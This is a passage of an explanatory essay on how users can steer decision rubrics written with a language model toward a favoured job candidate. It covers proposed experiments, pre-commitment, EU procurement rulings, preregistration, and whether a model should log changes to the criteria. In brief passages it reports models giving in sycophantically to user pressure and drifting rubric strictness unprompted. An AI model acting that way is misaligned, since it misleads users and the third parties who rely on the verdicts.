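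The employer could ask the user two months later, with no applications in view, how much communication should count in a job like this. A change that only supported the choice should have faded by then, unlike one based on something the user learned about the job. If the answer is back near 0.2, the 0.4 was probably partly due to Ben. This isn't proof, since people also forget good reasons, and the answer comes too late to help Ana.

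### An experiment with randomly assigned favourites

All of these comparisons leave some doubt about a single user. An experiment could avoid this problem by measuring steering across a group, but researchers would need to assign at random whom each participant prefers.

The researchers would give all participants the same job description and the same two candidates, Ana and Ben, who have opposite strengths and similar totals. A third of the participants would have a reason to prefer Ben, a third would have the same reason to prefer Ana, and the rest would have no assigned favourite. Participants would then each write a rubric with a language model and could revise it as much and for as long as they liked. The main result would be how often each candidate wins under the final rubrics.

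Random assignment matters because honest reasons for changing a rubric should be equally common in every group. Participants who like Ben will notice the client work in the job description, but participants who like Ana would notice it too if they read the description in the same way. Suppose Ben wins 65% of the time when he is the favourite, 50% when nobody is, and 40% when Ana is. The 25-point gap between the first and last figures can't come from the job or the candidates, which were the same for every group. It means that at least a quarter of participants would have reached a different verdict with the other favourite. We couldn't tell which participants these were, but we don't need to know that to measure the effect.

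The reason for the preference must have nothing to do with the job. A shared home town is better than a friendly interview, because a friendly interview is evidence of good communication, and a participant who responds to it may be refining the rubric. A small bonus if Ben wins would produce a stronger preference than the home town, but also more deliberate steering, so it would be useful to test the two in separate groups. Some participants won't care about the home town, but the researchers should still count them in the group they were assigned to, or the groups will stop being comparable.

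No published study seems to do all of this with a language model, but several have done part of it. The job-offer experiment by Simon and colleagues came closest, though it didn't use a model. The researchers randomly chose which of two jobs each of the 80 students would see with the attractive location. When the job at a store called Splendor had that location, 92% of students chose it. When the rival job had it, 72% chose the rival. The students rated the importance of the other features before and after choosing. For every feature except salary, the ratings of students who chose Splendor and those who chose the rival moved apart, generally in favour of the job they had picked.

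That comparison was between students who chose different jobs, not between the randomly assigned groups, so some of the difference could reflect tastes they already had, although the earlier ratings make this less of a worry. In the proposed experiment, the researchers should group participants by the favourite they were assigned and compare those groups.

Some participants with no assigned favourite will probably acquire one and steer towards it, so the researchers should ask them during the session whom they prefer and interpret this group's results with care. In the second experiment by Simon and colleagues, which dropped the two locations, 80 students were told of a possible takeover that gave them a reason to postpone their decision. Those who leaned towards the rival job had already begun to rate its features more favourably, though those who leaned towards Splendor showed no reliable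 shift.

*Biased Agents, Extreme Beliefs* (2026) offers another way to include a condition with no favourite, which is to test each person both with and without one. Its participants judge which of two urns they are dealing with in 27 scenarios where they have no reason to prefer either urn and 27 where they prefer one, with the two blocks in random order. Comparing each person's judgments across the two blocks makes small effects easier to detect. A rubric study could use the same design by giving each participant several different hiring decisions, some with a favourite and some without.

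A study of whether a model makes steering easier would need some participants to work alone. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) is an example of this design. Its participants decided how much of a possible £97 prize to give to charity after talking to ChatGPT-5.5, another person, or nobody. Those who received advice gave a provisional decision before their final one, so the researchers could see whether it changed. Those without advice gave only a final decision.

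A rubric experiment should ask for starting weights the same way in both groups. Asking gives a baseline, but it may also make people stick to those weights, as it might have done in the third police chief experiment. The researchers could ask only half of the participants in each group and check whether being asked affected the results.

By the usual statistical standards, the experiment would need about 95 participants with each favourite to detect a gap between 60% and 40%, and about 390 to detect one between 55% and 45%. Showing that the gap is 20 points with a model but only 10 without one would take roughly 760 participants in each of four groups. Measuring the final margin as well as the winner would probably reduce these numbers, because the margin also reflects changes too small to alter the verdict.

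The researchers would also want to know how much of the steering came from the user and how much from the model. A log can show who proposed each edit, but not how much each contributed when the user asked for more weight on a criterion and the model chose how much. It also won't include unstated trade-offs like those that Pan and colleagues found behind a model's verdicts, because they never become edits.

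It would help to have participants name their favourite in their first message in half of the sessions, and to instruct them not to reveal it in the other half. Suppose that, in response to the same request, the model raises the weight on communication to an average of 0.25 when it hasn't been told the favourite and 0.30 when it has been told that the user prefers Ben. If the weight comes from technical skill, the extra 0.05 adds 0.45 to Ben's margin, and researchers can attribute that 0.45 to the model. Another group could use a plain form that makes only the changes participants type, so any steering in that group would come from the participants alone.

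Even a large and careful experiment might underestimate or overestimate steering in real decisions. A shared home town is a weaker reason to want someone hired than an old friendship, and participants who don't have to work with the winner may not bother to argue for five turns. They may also guess the purpose of the study and lean the other way, as the men in the 2020 replication may have done. Employers could add a less controlled comparison by keeping transcripts of real hiring sessions and asking each user at the start whether they know any of the applicants.

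## Fixing the criteria before seeing the options

Preventing steering may take less work than measuring it afterward. Pre-commitment means fixing the criteria and weights before seeing the options. If the user gives communication a weight of 0.2 before any applications arrive, they can't have picked that weight because it hurts Ben. They would have picked the same weight if Ana had been the good communicator, so the choice passes the counterfactual test for steering.

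Random weights would pass that test too, so a rubric can be free of steering and still be bad. Pre-commitment also works only if the user doesn't know which applicants a choice will help, and many people already have the applications open when they start writing a rubric.

### Parents judging research on childcare

The third police chief experiment, on rating the criteria early, was small. Ebersole tested a similar idea on a large sample of people who were parents or expected to become parents. They read about studies comparing day care with care at home. The studies used either random assignment, in which chance decides which children go to day care, or statistical matching, which compares children in day care with similar children at home. Some participants had to say which method they considered more valid before they learned what the studies had found.

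Participants who hadn't committed first tended to reject the methods and findings of a study that contradicted their beliefs about childcare. Those who had committed first didn't show this tendency, and they changed their beliefs more in response to the evidence. Celniker (2022), in *Blinding Evaluations of Scientific Evidence Reveals and Reduces Partisan Biases*, reached a similar conclusion about political bias.

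People often believe what they would like to be true, so it is hard to tell whether a belief or a wish is biasing them. Tierney and colleagues separated the two by looking at participants who used or expected to use day care but believed that care at home was better for children. These people had reason to hope that the research would favour day care, but expected that it wouldn't. In a smaller study from 2011, such participants were biased towards what they hoped, whereas in Ebersole's data they were biased towards what they believed.

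So the childcare study is more relevant to users who sincerely believe a candidate is the best than to users who simply want that candidate to win. A user who thinks Ben is the best candidate might decide the total must be wrong and raise the weight on communication. Pre-commitment removed that kind of bias in the study. But the study can't show whether pre-commitment would stop a user who just wants an old friend to get the job, because wishes had no clear effect even on participants who hadn't committed.

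Tierney and colleagues acknowledge that it can be rational to doubt a study that contradicts what you believe. Likewise, a user with good reason to think highly of Ben may be right to suspect a rubric that ranks him last.

Ebersole's earlier experiments suggest that people also misreport what they thought beforehand. Participants reported how well they had expected to do on a hard anagram task, either before or after doing it. The predictions reported afterwards were closer to how they had done. A user who sees the totals and then recalls always having wanted 0.3 for communication could be making the same mistake. A note written before the applications arrived would help them check.

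### What public buyers in the EU must settle in advance

EU law requires public authorities to commit to their criteria before they see the bids. Under a 2004 directive, an authority that wanted the best overall offer, and not just the cheapest, had to publish its criteria and their relative weights in the tender documents. For example, a notice in TED (2023), the EU's online journal of public tenders, allots up to 80 points for quality and up to 20 for price in a contract worth almost 70 million euros. A newer directive has since replaced the 2004 one but changed little on this point, according to *Is a contracting authority obliged to disclose its evaluation methodology?* (2019), a note by the law firm Mills & Reeve.

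The 2004 directive allowed authorities to publish a range for each weight. In the hiring example, if experience stays at 0.3, a range of 0.2 to 0.4 for communication would let either Ana or Ben win. Authorities that could show that weighting wasn't possible were allowed to publish just the criteria's order of importance. In this example, the order would settle the result even though the range wouldn't, because Ben can't win if technical skill comes first and communication last.

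The European Court of Justice's *Lianakis & Ors* (2008) concerned the Greek town of Alexandroupolis, which wanted a land register and town plan for a small district. The town published three criteria in order of priority: experience, manpower and equipment, and ability to finish on time. Thirteen consultancies responded. The town's committee set weights of 60%, 20% and 20% and decided how to score each criterion only after opening the applications.

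The committee measured experience by the value of a firm's completed projects. Projects worth up to 500,000 euros earned no points, although the budget for this contract was only 461,737 euros. At the lower end of the scale, each further 500,000 euros earned 6 points. The winner scored 78 points and the next two bidders scored 72 and 70, so one of those steps equaled the gap between first and second place.

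The two losing groups argued that the winner owed its place to these late choices. Without deciding whether the committee had favoured anyone, the court ruled that an authority can't later set weights or sub-criteria that it hadn't told the bidders about. It also objected to the criteria because they measured the bidders rather than their bids.

An earlier ruling, ATI EAC (2005), had been more permissive. According to isurv's *Cases*, the authority had published everything except the weights for five headings under one criterion, which it added after receiving the tenders and shortly before opening the envelopes. The court allowed this on three conditions. The late weights must not alter the published criteria, include anything that could have affected how bidders prepared their bids, or rest on considerations likely to discriminate against one of them. The third condition comes close to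 the counterfactual definition of steering, and it is much easier to meet while the envelopes are still sealed.

In *TNS Dimarso* (2016), the European Court of Justice considered how an authority turns bids into scores. The Flemish Region had published a tender for a housing survey that gave quality and price equal weight. Its committee rated each bid's quality as high, satisfactory or low. Three of the four bids got "high", and the cheapest of those three won.

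The court ruled that an authority doesn't have to publish its scoring method. But it should normally fix the method before opening the bids, to avoid "any risk of favouritism", and the method may not change the published weights. The three-level scale appeared capable of changing them, because it made price decisive between bids with the same mark for quality. The court left the Belgian judges to check whether it did.

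The bids from this case show how much the method can matter. The table converts the basic prices into points out of 50 using two of the methods the Belgian court had mentioned. One gives each bid points in proportion to how close its price is to the lowest. The other gives 50 to the cheapest bid and 0 to the most expensive, and scores the rest on a linear scale by price.

| Bidder | Quality | Price in euros | Proportional points | Points from dearest to cheapest |
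|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Information & Data | Low | 842,608 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| Ipsos Belgium (winner) | High | 913,570 | 46.1 | 25.5 |
| Significant GfK | High | 975,520 | 43.2 | 4.1 |
| Dimarso | High | 987,360 | 42.7 | 0.0 |

Suppose the committee had also marked quality out of 50. Dimarso would have overtaken Ipsos with a quality lead of more than 3.4 points if price had been scored with proportional points, but it would have needed a lead of more than 25.5 points under the other method. Quality and price each count for half in both cases, so if a user fixes a rubric's weights but not its scoring method, the choice of method can still change which option wins.

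These rulings establish what is lawful, but they aren't evidence that setting criteria early leads to better purchases. They also protect bidders who write their offers to fit the published weights and would be hurt by a late change even if nobody meant to help a rival. Job applicants can adapt much less to published criteria. Ana, for example, can't acquire five years of client work before the deadline.

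### Preregistration

Scientists have a similar practice called preregistration, in which they publish their hypotheses, methods and planned analysis before they collect data. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) describes how the practice spread from medicine to psychology after many published findings failed to replicate. In one large project, 97% of the original studies had reported statistically significant results, but only 36% of the replications did.

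Preregistered studies tend to report smaller effects and more null results, as one would expect if researchers had less freedom to search for a positive result. For example, Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015) found that 17 of 30 large American heart disease trials published before 2000 reported a significant benefit, compared with 2 of 25 published later, when researchers had to register trials in advance. The treatments may also have changed, so registration may not explain the whole difference.

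A registered plan helps only if somebody compares it with the result. Ben Goldacre and colleagues (2019) did this for 67 trials in five leading medical journals and judged that 58 needed a letter of correction.

Vaccaro argues that research with language models may need preregistration even more, because trying another prompt takes seconds, costs pennies and leaves no trace in the published paper. Vaccaro tested whether an irrelevant number sways a model's estimates, using 2,430 combinations of model, prompt and other settings. Depending on the combination, a researcher could have reported a strong effect, no effect or a reversed effect.

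Vaccaro proposes a template in which researchers state the exact model version, the full text of each prompt and how many prompts they tried beforehand. Trying fifteen prompts isn't necessarily wrong, but readers should know about it because the researcher may have kept the one that gave the expected answer. For the same reason, readers should know if a rubric went through fifteen drafts.

A dishonest researcher can run an analysis on a released model first and preregister it afterwards. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, suggest committing to an analysis and then running it on the next suitable model to come out. Because that model doesn't exist yet when the researcher commits, the researcher can't have tuned the prompt to it. In their data, the median wait for such a model would have been about ten days.

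They tested the idea on two tasks with known answers. In the first, models had to classify 100 peer reviews from 2020 as written by a person or an AI. Almost certainly, people wrote all of them. In the second, models had to pick which of two days in a food diary had fewer calories, and the later day was lower about half the time. The researchers ran each of 20 models in 11 ways. They counted a result as false if a model attributed at least 3% of the reviews to AI or picked the later day at least 53% of the time.

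Most setups that produced a false result with one model did not do so with the next (17 of 23 for the reviews and 32 of 44 for the diaries). Thomas and colleagues then preregistered their own experiment. Seven setups had produced a false result with the last model before registration, and only one did so with the first eligible model released afterwards.

In their published results for the diary task, 24% of all usable combinations gave a false result, compared with 27% of those that had given one with the previous model. A dishonest researcher therefore gained almost nothing by searching for a prompt that "worked", as the method intends. But many of these false results were probably small chance fluctuations, which rarely repeat anyway. In the review task the figures were 12% and 26%, so searching still gave some advantage.

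A researcher could still register many plans privately and publish the one that succeeds. Thomas and colleagues point out that registries limit this by blocking near-duplicates or by making plans public after a delay. Similarly, a user could freeze five rubrics in five chats and keep the one on which Ben scores highest. Sending a single dated copy of the rubric to a colleague before opening the applications would help prevent this.

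### When an early rubric doesn't help

Suppose the user knows Ben well before the company advertises the job, but has never heard of Ana. Weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 would raise Ben's total from 6.1 to 7.3, while Ana would score only 5.9 when she applies. Nobody changed this rubric after the applications arrived, so comparing its versions would not expose the bias. A public official could do the same by writing a tender to fit a favourite supplier's product. Someone who doesn't know the likely candidates should set the weights, or the user should at least disclose whom they know.

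If the criteria are vague, a user can still choose what they mean after seeing the options. For example, a user who has given "experience" a weight of 0.3 can read the applications and then decide that it means experience with clients, as in the original chat. The Greek committee had similar freedom when it chose to measure experience in euros. Sanchez-Graells, in *How precisely must evaluation rules be described in procurement documents?*, criticises the EU's General Court for accepting loosely described evaluation rules, and argues that this may conflict with the *Lianakis* ruling.

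Freezing a rubric also prevents the user from improving it with what they learn from the real cases. Whether freezing is worthwhile depends on how good the first draft is. In the earlier invented example, Ben's win multiplied the odds that he was the best candidate by about 2.7 without steering, and by about 1.4 with a 50% chance of successful steering. Suppose a frozen first draft puts Ben first 70% of the time when he is the best and 40% of the time when he isn't. His win then multiplies the odds by 1.75, so freezing is worse than honest refinement but better than risking steering. If the draft is poorer and those figures are 60% and 45%, his win multiplies the odds by only about 1.3, and the company would have done better to let the user revise.

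### Practising on other cases first

Trying the rubric on last year's applicants, as suggested earlier, can be part of a fuller procedure:

1. Write the rubric with the model from the job description, before either has seen the current applications.
2. Try it on past or invented applicants, and revise it as often as seems useful.
3. Freeze everything that can affect the result, including the wording, weights, scales, minimum scores, model and prompt.
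4. Score the real applicants and record the verdict.
5. If a gap appears later, apply the change to every applicant, and write the reason and the new verdict beside the original one.

Pairs of past applicants with opposite strengths are the most useful for practice. In the pair from the previous section, one applicant scored 4, 5 and 10 and the other scored 8, 7 and 4. If the weight for experience stays at 0.3, they tie when communication has a weight of 0.34. A manager who would rather have hired the first applicant wants a higher weight for communication, and one who prefers the second wants a lower one.

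Ana and Ben tie at almost the same weight, 0.344, so the manager's answer about two strangers would nearly settle the choice between them. A user who knows Ben could predict this and answer to get the result they want, so it would be better to ask someone who has never met him.

Practice may well lead to the same rubric the user reached in the original chat, and Ben would then win by the same margin. But his win would be better evidence this time, because nobody would have chosen the criteria after seeing that he was behind.

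Practice won't reveal every gap. Suppose the team instead froze the first draft, and the user now proposes giving communication more weight and making the licence that Ben has and Ana lacks a minimum requirement. The team could test each change separately in the record.

| Rubric | Reason for the change | Ana | Ben | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen version | None | 7.4 | 6.1 | Ana |
| Communication at 0.3, technical skill at 0.4 | The job involves clients | 6.9 | 6.5 | Ana |
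| Licence as a minimum requirement | The law requires one | Doesn't qualify | 6.1 | Ben |

A colleague can see that the licence decides the outcome, and can look up the law in a few minutes. They don't have to settle the argument about communication, because Ana ranks first with or without that change. Preregistered studies treat late ideas similarly, reporting them as exploratory, separately from the planned analysis.

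Some of these steps have more support than others. Studies described earlier found that trying criteria on examples can improve them but can also introduce mistakes. Ebersole's result supports committing before the outcome is known, at least as a guard against the influence of existing beliefs. The test by Thomas and colleagues is the closest to the whole sequence, because they finished a procedure on available models, froze it and applied it to a new one. But they held back a model, whereas in hiring it would be the applicants who were held back. Nobody appears to have tested whether keeping the original verdict beside later changes makes people steer less.

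No published experiment seems to have tested the full procedure on rubrics that people write with a language model. The study with randomly assigned favourites could test it if half of the participants practised, then froze their rubrics before learning who had applied, while the rest revised freely. The researchers would compare how much the assigned favourite affects the verdict in each half. They should also check how well both sets of rubrics identify good performers among past recruits, because freezing a rubric could reduce steering but lead to worse choices.

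## Whether a model should track changes to the criteria and point them out

Freezing a rubric takes planning, and in the original hiring chat nobody planned anything. The model took part in both of the changes that put Ben ahead, and could have pointed this out when the user asked for a clean copy. Whether it should have depends on which of four acts we have in mind:

- keeping a change log, which records each version of the rubric, who proposed each change, the reason for it and its effect on the verdict
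- showing the log when the user asks
- mentioning unprompted that the changes altered the verdict
- declining to present the result as impartial

A log of that chat would be short.

| Change | Who proposed it | Reason | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | The model | None recorded | 7.4 | 6.1 |
| Communication from 0.2 to 0.3, technical skill from 0.5 to 0.4 | The user asked for more weight; the model chose how much | The job involves clients | 6.9 | 6.5 |
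| "Experience" becomes "experience with clients" | The user objected; the model wrote the wording and the new scores | Back-office years hardly count | 6.3 | 6.8 |

Keeping a log doesn't accuse the user of anything, so most objections to speaking up don't apply to it. The log is more reliable if the software records each change as it happens. A model that reconstructs the history at the end may supply better reasons than the user gave, and may no longer have access to the start of the conversation. In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) noted that ChatGPT truncates very long conversations and that users may not know which parts the model can still read.

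A model may need only a small edit to avoid presenting the result as impartial. If the user wants a covering note stating that the criteria were "fixed in advance", the model can write the note but replace that claim with the true statement that the user revised the criteria after seeing the first scores. The word "impartial" is harder to judge, because honest refinement could have produced the same rubric. Since the model doesn't know whether the result is impartial, it can leave the word out without calling the result biased.

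### Reasons to speak up

One reason for the model to point out changes without being asked is that it helped produce the result. According to the log, it chose the size of the new weight, the new wording and the new scores. A human assistant who had made those choices would owe the user an account of them. The argument is weaker when the user dictates every weight, because the model is then more like a spreadsheet, which nobody expects to comment on the numbers people type into it.

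The model can also read the whole sequence of changes, while a colleague usually gets only the final rubric. It can work out that Ana led by 1.3 under the first draft, that Ben now leads by 0.5, and that Ana would lead by 0.4 if the user undid either change. But the user may have tried six sets of weights in another chat and pasted the best set into this one, so the lack of a warning from the model doesn't show that the rubric is sound.

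Users may not notice the pattern themselves. This user saw Ben overtake Ana, but may not have noticed that both of their objections helped Ben, or that they stopped objecting once he led. In the original police chief experiments, people who adjusted their criteria to suit a candidate tended to feel more objective. A user who is steering on purpose already knows about the pattern, so pointing it out tells them only that the model has noticed it.

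The verdict also affects people outside the conversation. Ana may lose a job because of it, and a hiring panel may approve it without knowing that the first draft ranked her first. This is a good reason to keep an accurate record of the changes, but a weaker reason to mention them in the chat, because the panel will never read the chat and the user can send a copy without the remark. To protect the panel, the history has to be in the document it receives.

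### Objections and replies

The criteria are the user's to choose, and a model has no standing to overrule them. Telling the user which changes mattered respects that choice, but it isn't neutral, because a user who hears that Ana "originally won" may go back to the first draft, although the model made up the weights in it when it knew little about the job.

The model can avoid this by giving the weight at which the leading candidate changes. With the current scores and experience weighted at 0.3, Ben leads if communication is weighted above about 0.24. The user can then consider whether communication matters that much for the job, without treating the first draft as the standard.

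A warning may also offend people or discourage them from making good corrections. An honest user who is told that the last change "happened to favour Ben" may withdraw it to avoid looking biased, and the rubric will then undervalue client work. Careful wording reduces these problems but does not eliminate them.

Someone could also use a log against the user. A rejected applicant, or a manager looking for a reason to discipline someone, could quote the line showing that communication gained weight while Ana was ahead. The line would be accurate, but it wouldn't show the user's motive. Users who expect this may do their thinking in another chat and bring only the finished rubric into the official one. Their logs would then look cleaner than those of honest users who worked in the open.

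Defenders of logging can reply that the log also protects an honest user, who can show that the reason about clients came from the job description. It protects Ana too, since she has no other way to learn what happened. I doubt either reply would persuade a nervous employee, so it matters who can open the log. An employer could let the user keep it private while experimenting, and require it only for the rubric that goes to the panel.

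The model may also have caused the drift. Asgari and colleagues found that Claude models made rubrics much stricter or more lenient over a few rounds of review, with no user pushing them. If a model did this and then warned the user about shifting criteria, it would be blaming the user for its own changes. This is a reason against warnings about the user's conduct, but it strengthens the case for logging who proposed what. It is also a reason to have ordinary software store the versions and calculate the totals, so that the record doesn't depend on the model's account of what it did.

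### Why most accusations could be wrong

The objection about motives is that nobody can infer them from edits, which is a problem even for a good detector. Suppose users steer in 100 of 1,000 sessions. A detector that catches 80% of the steered sessions and wrongly flags 10% of the rest would flag 80 steered sessions and 90 others.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steered | 80 | 20 | 100 |
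| Not steered | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 170 | 830 | 1,000 |

The detector is informative, since a flag raises the probability that a user is steering from 10% to 47%. But 90 of the 170 flags are wrong, so a model that accused every flagged user would be wrong 53% of the time.

The share of flags that are wrong depends heavily on how common steering is. If 30% of users steer, 23% of flags are wrong, but if only 2% steer, 86% are wrong. Nobody knows what share of users steer rubrics. If 10% do, reducing wrong flags to one in five would require a detector that wrongly flags only about 2% of honest sessions. That would be very hard to achieve, because an honest user and a steering one can type the same requests.

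Mistaken warnings do more harm if honest users act on them. Suppose a third of the 90 honest users drop a good change after the warning, and a quarter of the 80 steering users reconsider a bad one. The warnings would make 30 rubrics worse and 20 better. Different guesses could reverse that result, so a developer would need to measure both effects before deciding that warnings help.

### Stating a fact instead

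The model can say that Ana won under the first weights and Ben wins under the new ones. That is true whether the user is steering the result or refining the criteria, so the false-alarm calculation doesn't apply to it. If the model instead said "You seem to be adjusting the criteria to favour Ben", it would be making an accusation it can't support.

This statement is true but could mislead, because it leaves out the new definition of experience, without which Ana would still be ahead. A fuller version would be: "Ana led by 1.3 in the first draft and Ben leads by 0.5 now. Undoing either change would put Ana back in front." The user then knows that Ben's lead depends on both changes and can check the reasons for each.

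People also wonder why they are being told something. If the model mentions the earlier winner only when it suspects steering, users will soon learn to hear the remark as an accusation, and the 53% problem will return. The model should therefore follow a fixed rule regardless of the user's motive, such as mentioning the earlier winner whenever the current rubric picks a different one from the first draft. It must also follow the rule when the change helps a candidate the user doesn't seem to like.

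Timing matters because the same information can help a user steer the result. If the model reports after the first objection that Ana still leads by 0.4, a user who wants Ben to win learns how much further the scores have to move. A remark at the end, when the user asks for a clean copy, is less useful for steering and interrupts the work only once, but by then the user may have settled on Ben and be reluctant to reconsider.

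After pointing out the two changes, the model could put the counterfactual test to the user by asking, "Would you make the same two changes if they helped Ana?" The user is the only person who might know the answer. They could be wrong, but the model doesn't have to guess.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

Several passages in the October 2025 Model Spec are relevant to these acts, although none concerns rubrics. To avoid sycophancy, OpenAI wanted the model to be a "firm sounding board" and not to change its stance solely to agree with the user. For subjective questions, it asked the model to state its assumptions and give a rationale. A model that did this would explain why it had given technical skill half the weight, so the user could dispute its reasoning as well as the number.

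The rule against lying also barred the model from misleading users or third parties by "deliberately withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding of the truth". The hiring user saw the totals at each step, so the model didn't hide them, but the user may not know that Ana would win without either change. OpenAI also asked for a summary of important side effects of the model's advice or actions, with a "more detailed audit trail upon request", which is similar to a short remark backed by a log.

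A separate guideline covered conversations that seem to conflict with the user's longer-term goals, which the model should assume include truth-seeking. The model should "briefly and respectfully note this discrepancy" and then accept the user's decision. In OpenAI's example, a user who has been saving for a home asks for a resignation letter, and the model mentions the savings before drafting it. Applied to a rubric, this supports pointing out a change to the criteria once, then not raising it again if the user wants to continue.

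In the same document, OpenAI also barred the model from steering users towards an agenda of its own, including by selective emphasis. That would rule out commenting only on changes that hurt the model's preferred candidate. Under the heading of fairness, OpenAI asked the model to apply the same standards in similar cases. For example, identical proofs by students called Mike and Maria should get the same score. Lowering Ana's score because the user likes Ben would break that rule even if every change to the weights was legitimate.

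The support for declining to call the result impartial is weaker than it first appears, because the honesty rule was a default that a user could override with an explicit instruction. OpenAI explained in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that requiring an explicit instruction keeps such a shift "transparent and legible". The shift is clear to the user who gives the instruction, but not to a panel that reads the covering note. OpenAI did warn that using a model's output to mislead others may break its separate usage policies.

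The same explanation supports the objection about motives. OpenAI acknowledged that a model rarely knows the user's full situation, intent or "downstream use". In one of its examples, a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company, and the model should write it without first demanding an ethical justification. A user who changes a criterion's weight has at least as strong a claim not to be lectured.

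OpenAI has since revised the document. According to its *Model Release Notes*, an August 2026 update clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises, such as a user's mistaken claim that Ana has never met a client. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the Spec around five values, which it announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Two of them lead to different answers here. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that honesty includes being truthful about what the model does, and that supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand and choose for themselves.

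*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, a blog post by Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), quotes a passage on this tension. Under it, the model may raise consequences the user has overlooked and help them reflect, for example before they send an angry email, but it should not treat its prediction of what they would decide on reflection as their decision. So the model could ask the hiring user about the swap, but expecting them to regret the new weights would not justify restoring the old ones. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and teach little about difficult cases. A request for 0.3 instead of 0.25 is one of the difficult cases.

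Anthropic takes a similar position with fewer rules. Its announcement of a new constitution for Claude, the document that sets out the values it wants the model to have, describes a model that speaks frankly and treats users as "intelligent adults capable of deciding what is good for them". Anthropic's Amanda Askell told Axios, in *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026), that saying something hard to hear can be a way of caring for a person, provided it isn't harsh. This approach favours telling users that the changes reversed the result and letting them decide what to do next.

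Both companies admit that their models don't always behave as intended. In an Anthropic study of people asking Claude for personal guidance, quoted on Simon Willison's blog, an automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9% of all conversations but 25% of those about relationships. Models also give in more often as a user keeps pushing, as earlier sections described. A model that has just given in to a user about a criterion's weight may be poorly placed to point out the change, which is another reason to have the software do it.

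### Whether warnings and disclosures change decisions

Experiments on related warnings suggest that a warning's content matters a good deal. In *Considering the Opposite* (1984), Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston gave students with strong views on the death penalty two studies with opposing results. Telling students to be as objective and unbiased as possible didn't reduce their bias, but it did help to ask whether they would have judged a study the same way if its results had pointed the other way. The swap question about Ana prompts the same exercise, though a printed instruction from a psychologist may carry more weight than a chatbot's question.

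*Left, Right, and Gender*, cited earlier for its measures of uneven attention, tested something closer to a change log. Participants picked a committee of ten from a set of fictitious politicians. Some saw the politicians they had already examined marked in colour as they worked, and some saw a summary afterwards that compared their attention with the full set. It was inconclusive whether this made decisions less biased. There was mixed evidence that seeing their history, especially the summary, made people more aware of possible bias. A log of changes to the criteria could similarly inform a user without changing whom they hire.

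General warnings about an AI system can fail too. In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues had people write about political topics with an assistant whose suggestions favoured one side. Participants' views moved towards that side, and most didn't notice the bias. Warning them about it, before or after they wrote, didn't reduce the effect. This is discouraging for the idea that a model can offset its influence on a rubric by telling users about it, although the warning in the study was about the assistant in general and didn't point to a specific change the user could undo.

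Specific disclosures have done better. Sunnie Kim and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer medical questions, some with the help of an AI search tool. When the tool's answers included first-person expressions of doubt, such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with them less and got more questions right. A model output such as "I chose 0.3, and 0.25 would have been as reasonable" would be a similar disclosure. The medical questions had correct answers, however, so the researchers could tell that the caution helped.

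Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos (2021) compared ordinary AI explanations with designs that forced people to think, for instance by making them decide before they saw the AI's suggestion. These designs made people less likely to accept wrong suggestions, but people liked the most effective ones least. A company that chooses features by user satisfaction would therefore probably drop an effective remark about changes to the criteria.

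Disclosure may even make matters worse. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore had people estimate the value of coins in a jar, with help from advisers who had seen the jar more closely. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was high. When they had to disclose this, they suggested even higher values, and the people they advised didn't discount the advice enough. A user who attaches a change log to the rubric might feel free to push harder for Ben, and a panel might trust the rubric more because it looks open.

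None of these experiments had a model tell users that their revisions had reversed a verdict, so the central question remains unanswered. The study with randomly assigned favourites could test this by giving some people in each group a factual remark before the clean copy, others an accusation, and the rest nothing. The main measure would be whether the gap between the groups' winners shrinks. Researchers could also plant a plain error in the first draft, such as a weight that contradicts the job description, and check whether either message stops people from correcting it.

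### A sofa, a hiring panel and a published ranking

The case against pointing out changes is strongest for a private purchase, such as the sofa described earlier, because nobody else relies on the result. An unprompted remark would be tiresome, and a log is useful only if the buyer wants to look back. The case is weaker when a flatmate is sharing the cost and the buyer asks the model to tell them that the green sofa "scored best". The model can write that message and add that the grey one led until the weights changed.

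The arguments for and against tracking changes are both strongest in hiring. Ana has a lot to lose and can't see the chat, the panel will probably trust the table, and the model helped to write it. But the user may know the job far better than the model does, and an entry in a log could damage the user's career. The best compromise seems to be for the model to comment at the end, following a fixed rule, and for a log to go to the panel with the final rubric. The panel should read the log as a list of reasons to check, because treating each reversal as misconduct would teach users to hide their drafts.

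An unprompted remark from the model is less useful for a published ranking. Small changes to the criteria shift so many positions in a long ranking that a model required to report every shift would be commenting constantly. The compilers may also have made most of their decisions in meetings, for reasons the model never learned about, such as missing data. Showing readers how far each entry moves under other reasonable weights would be more informative.

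Declining to vouch for the result matters most when readers can't question the person who chose the weights. A university might revise a ranking until the university comes first, then ask the model for a press release about an "independent" league table that thousands of applicants could read. The model can leave out "independent", write the rest, and offer a note on methods that lists the earlier versions and where the university ranked in each.
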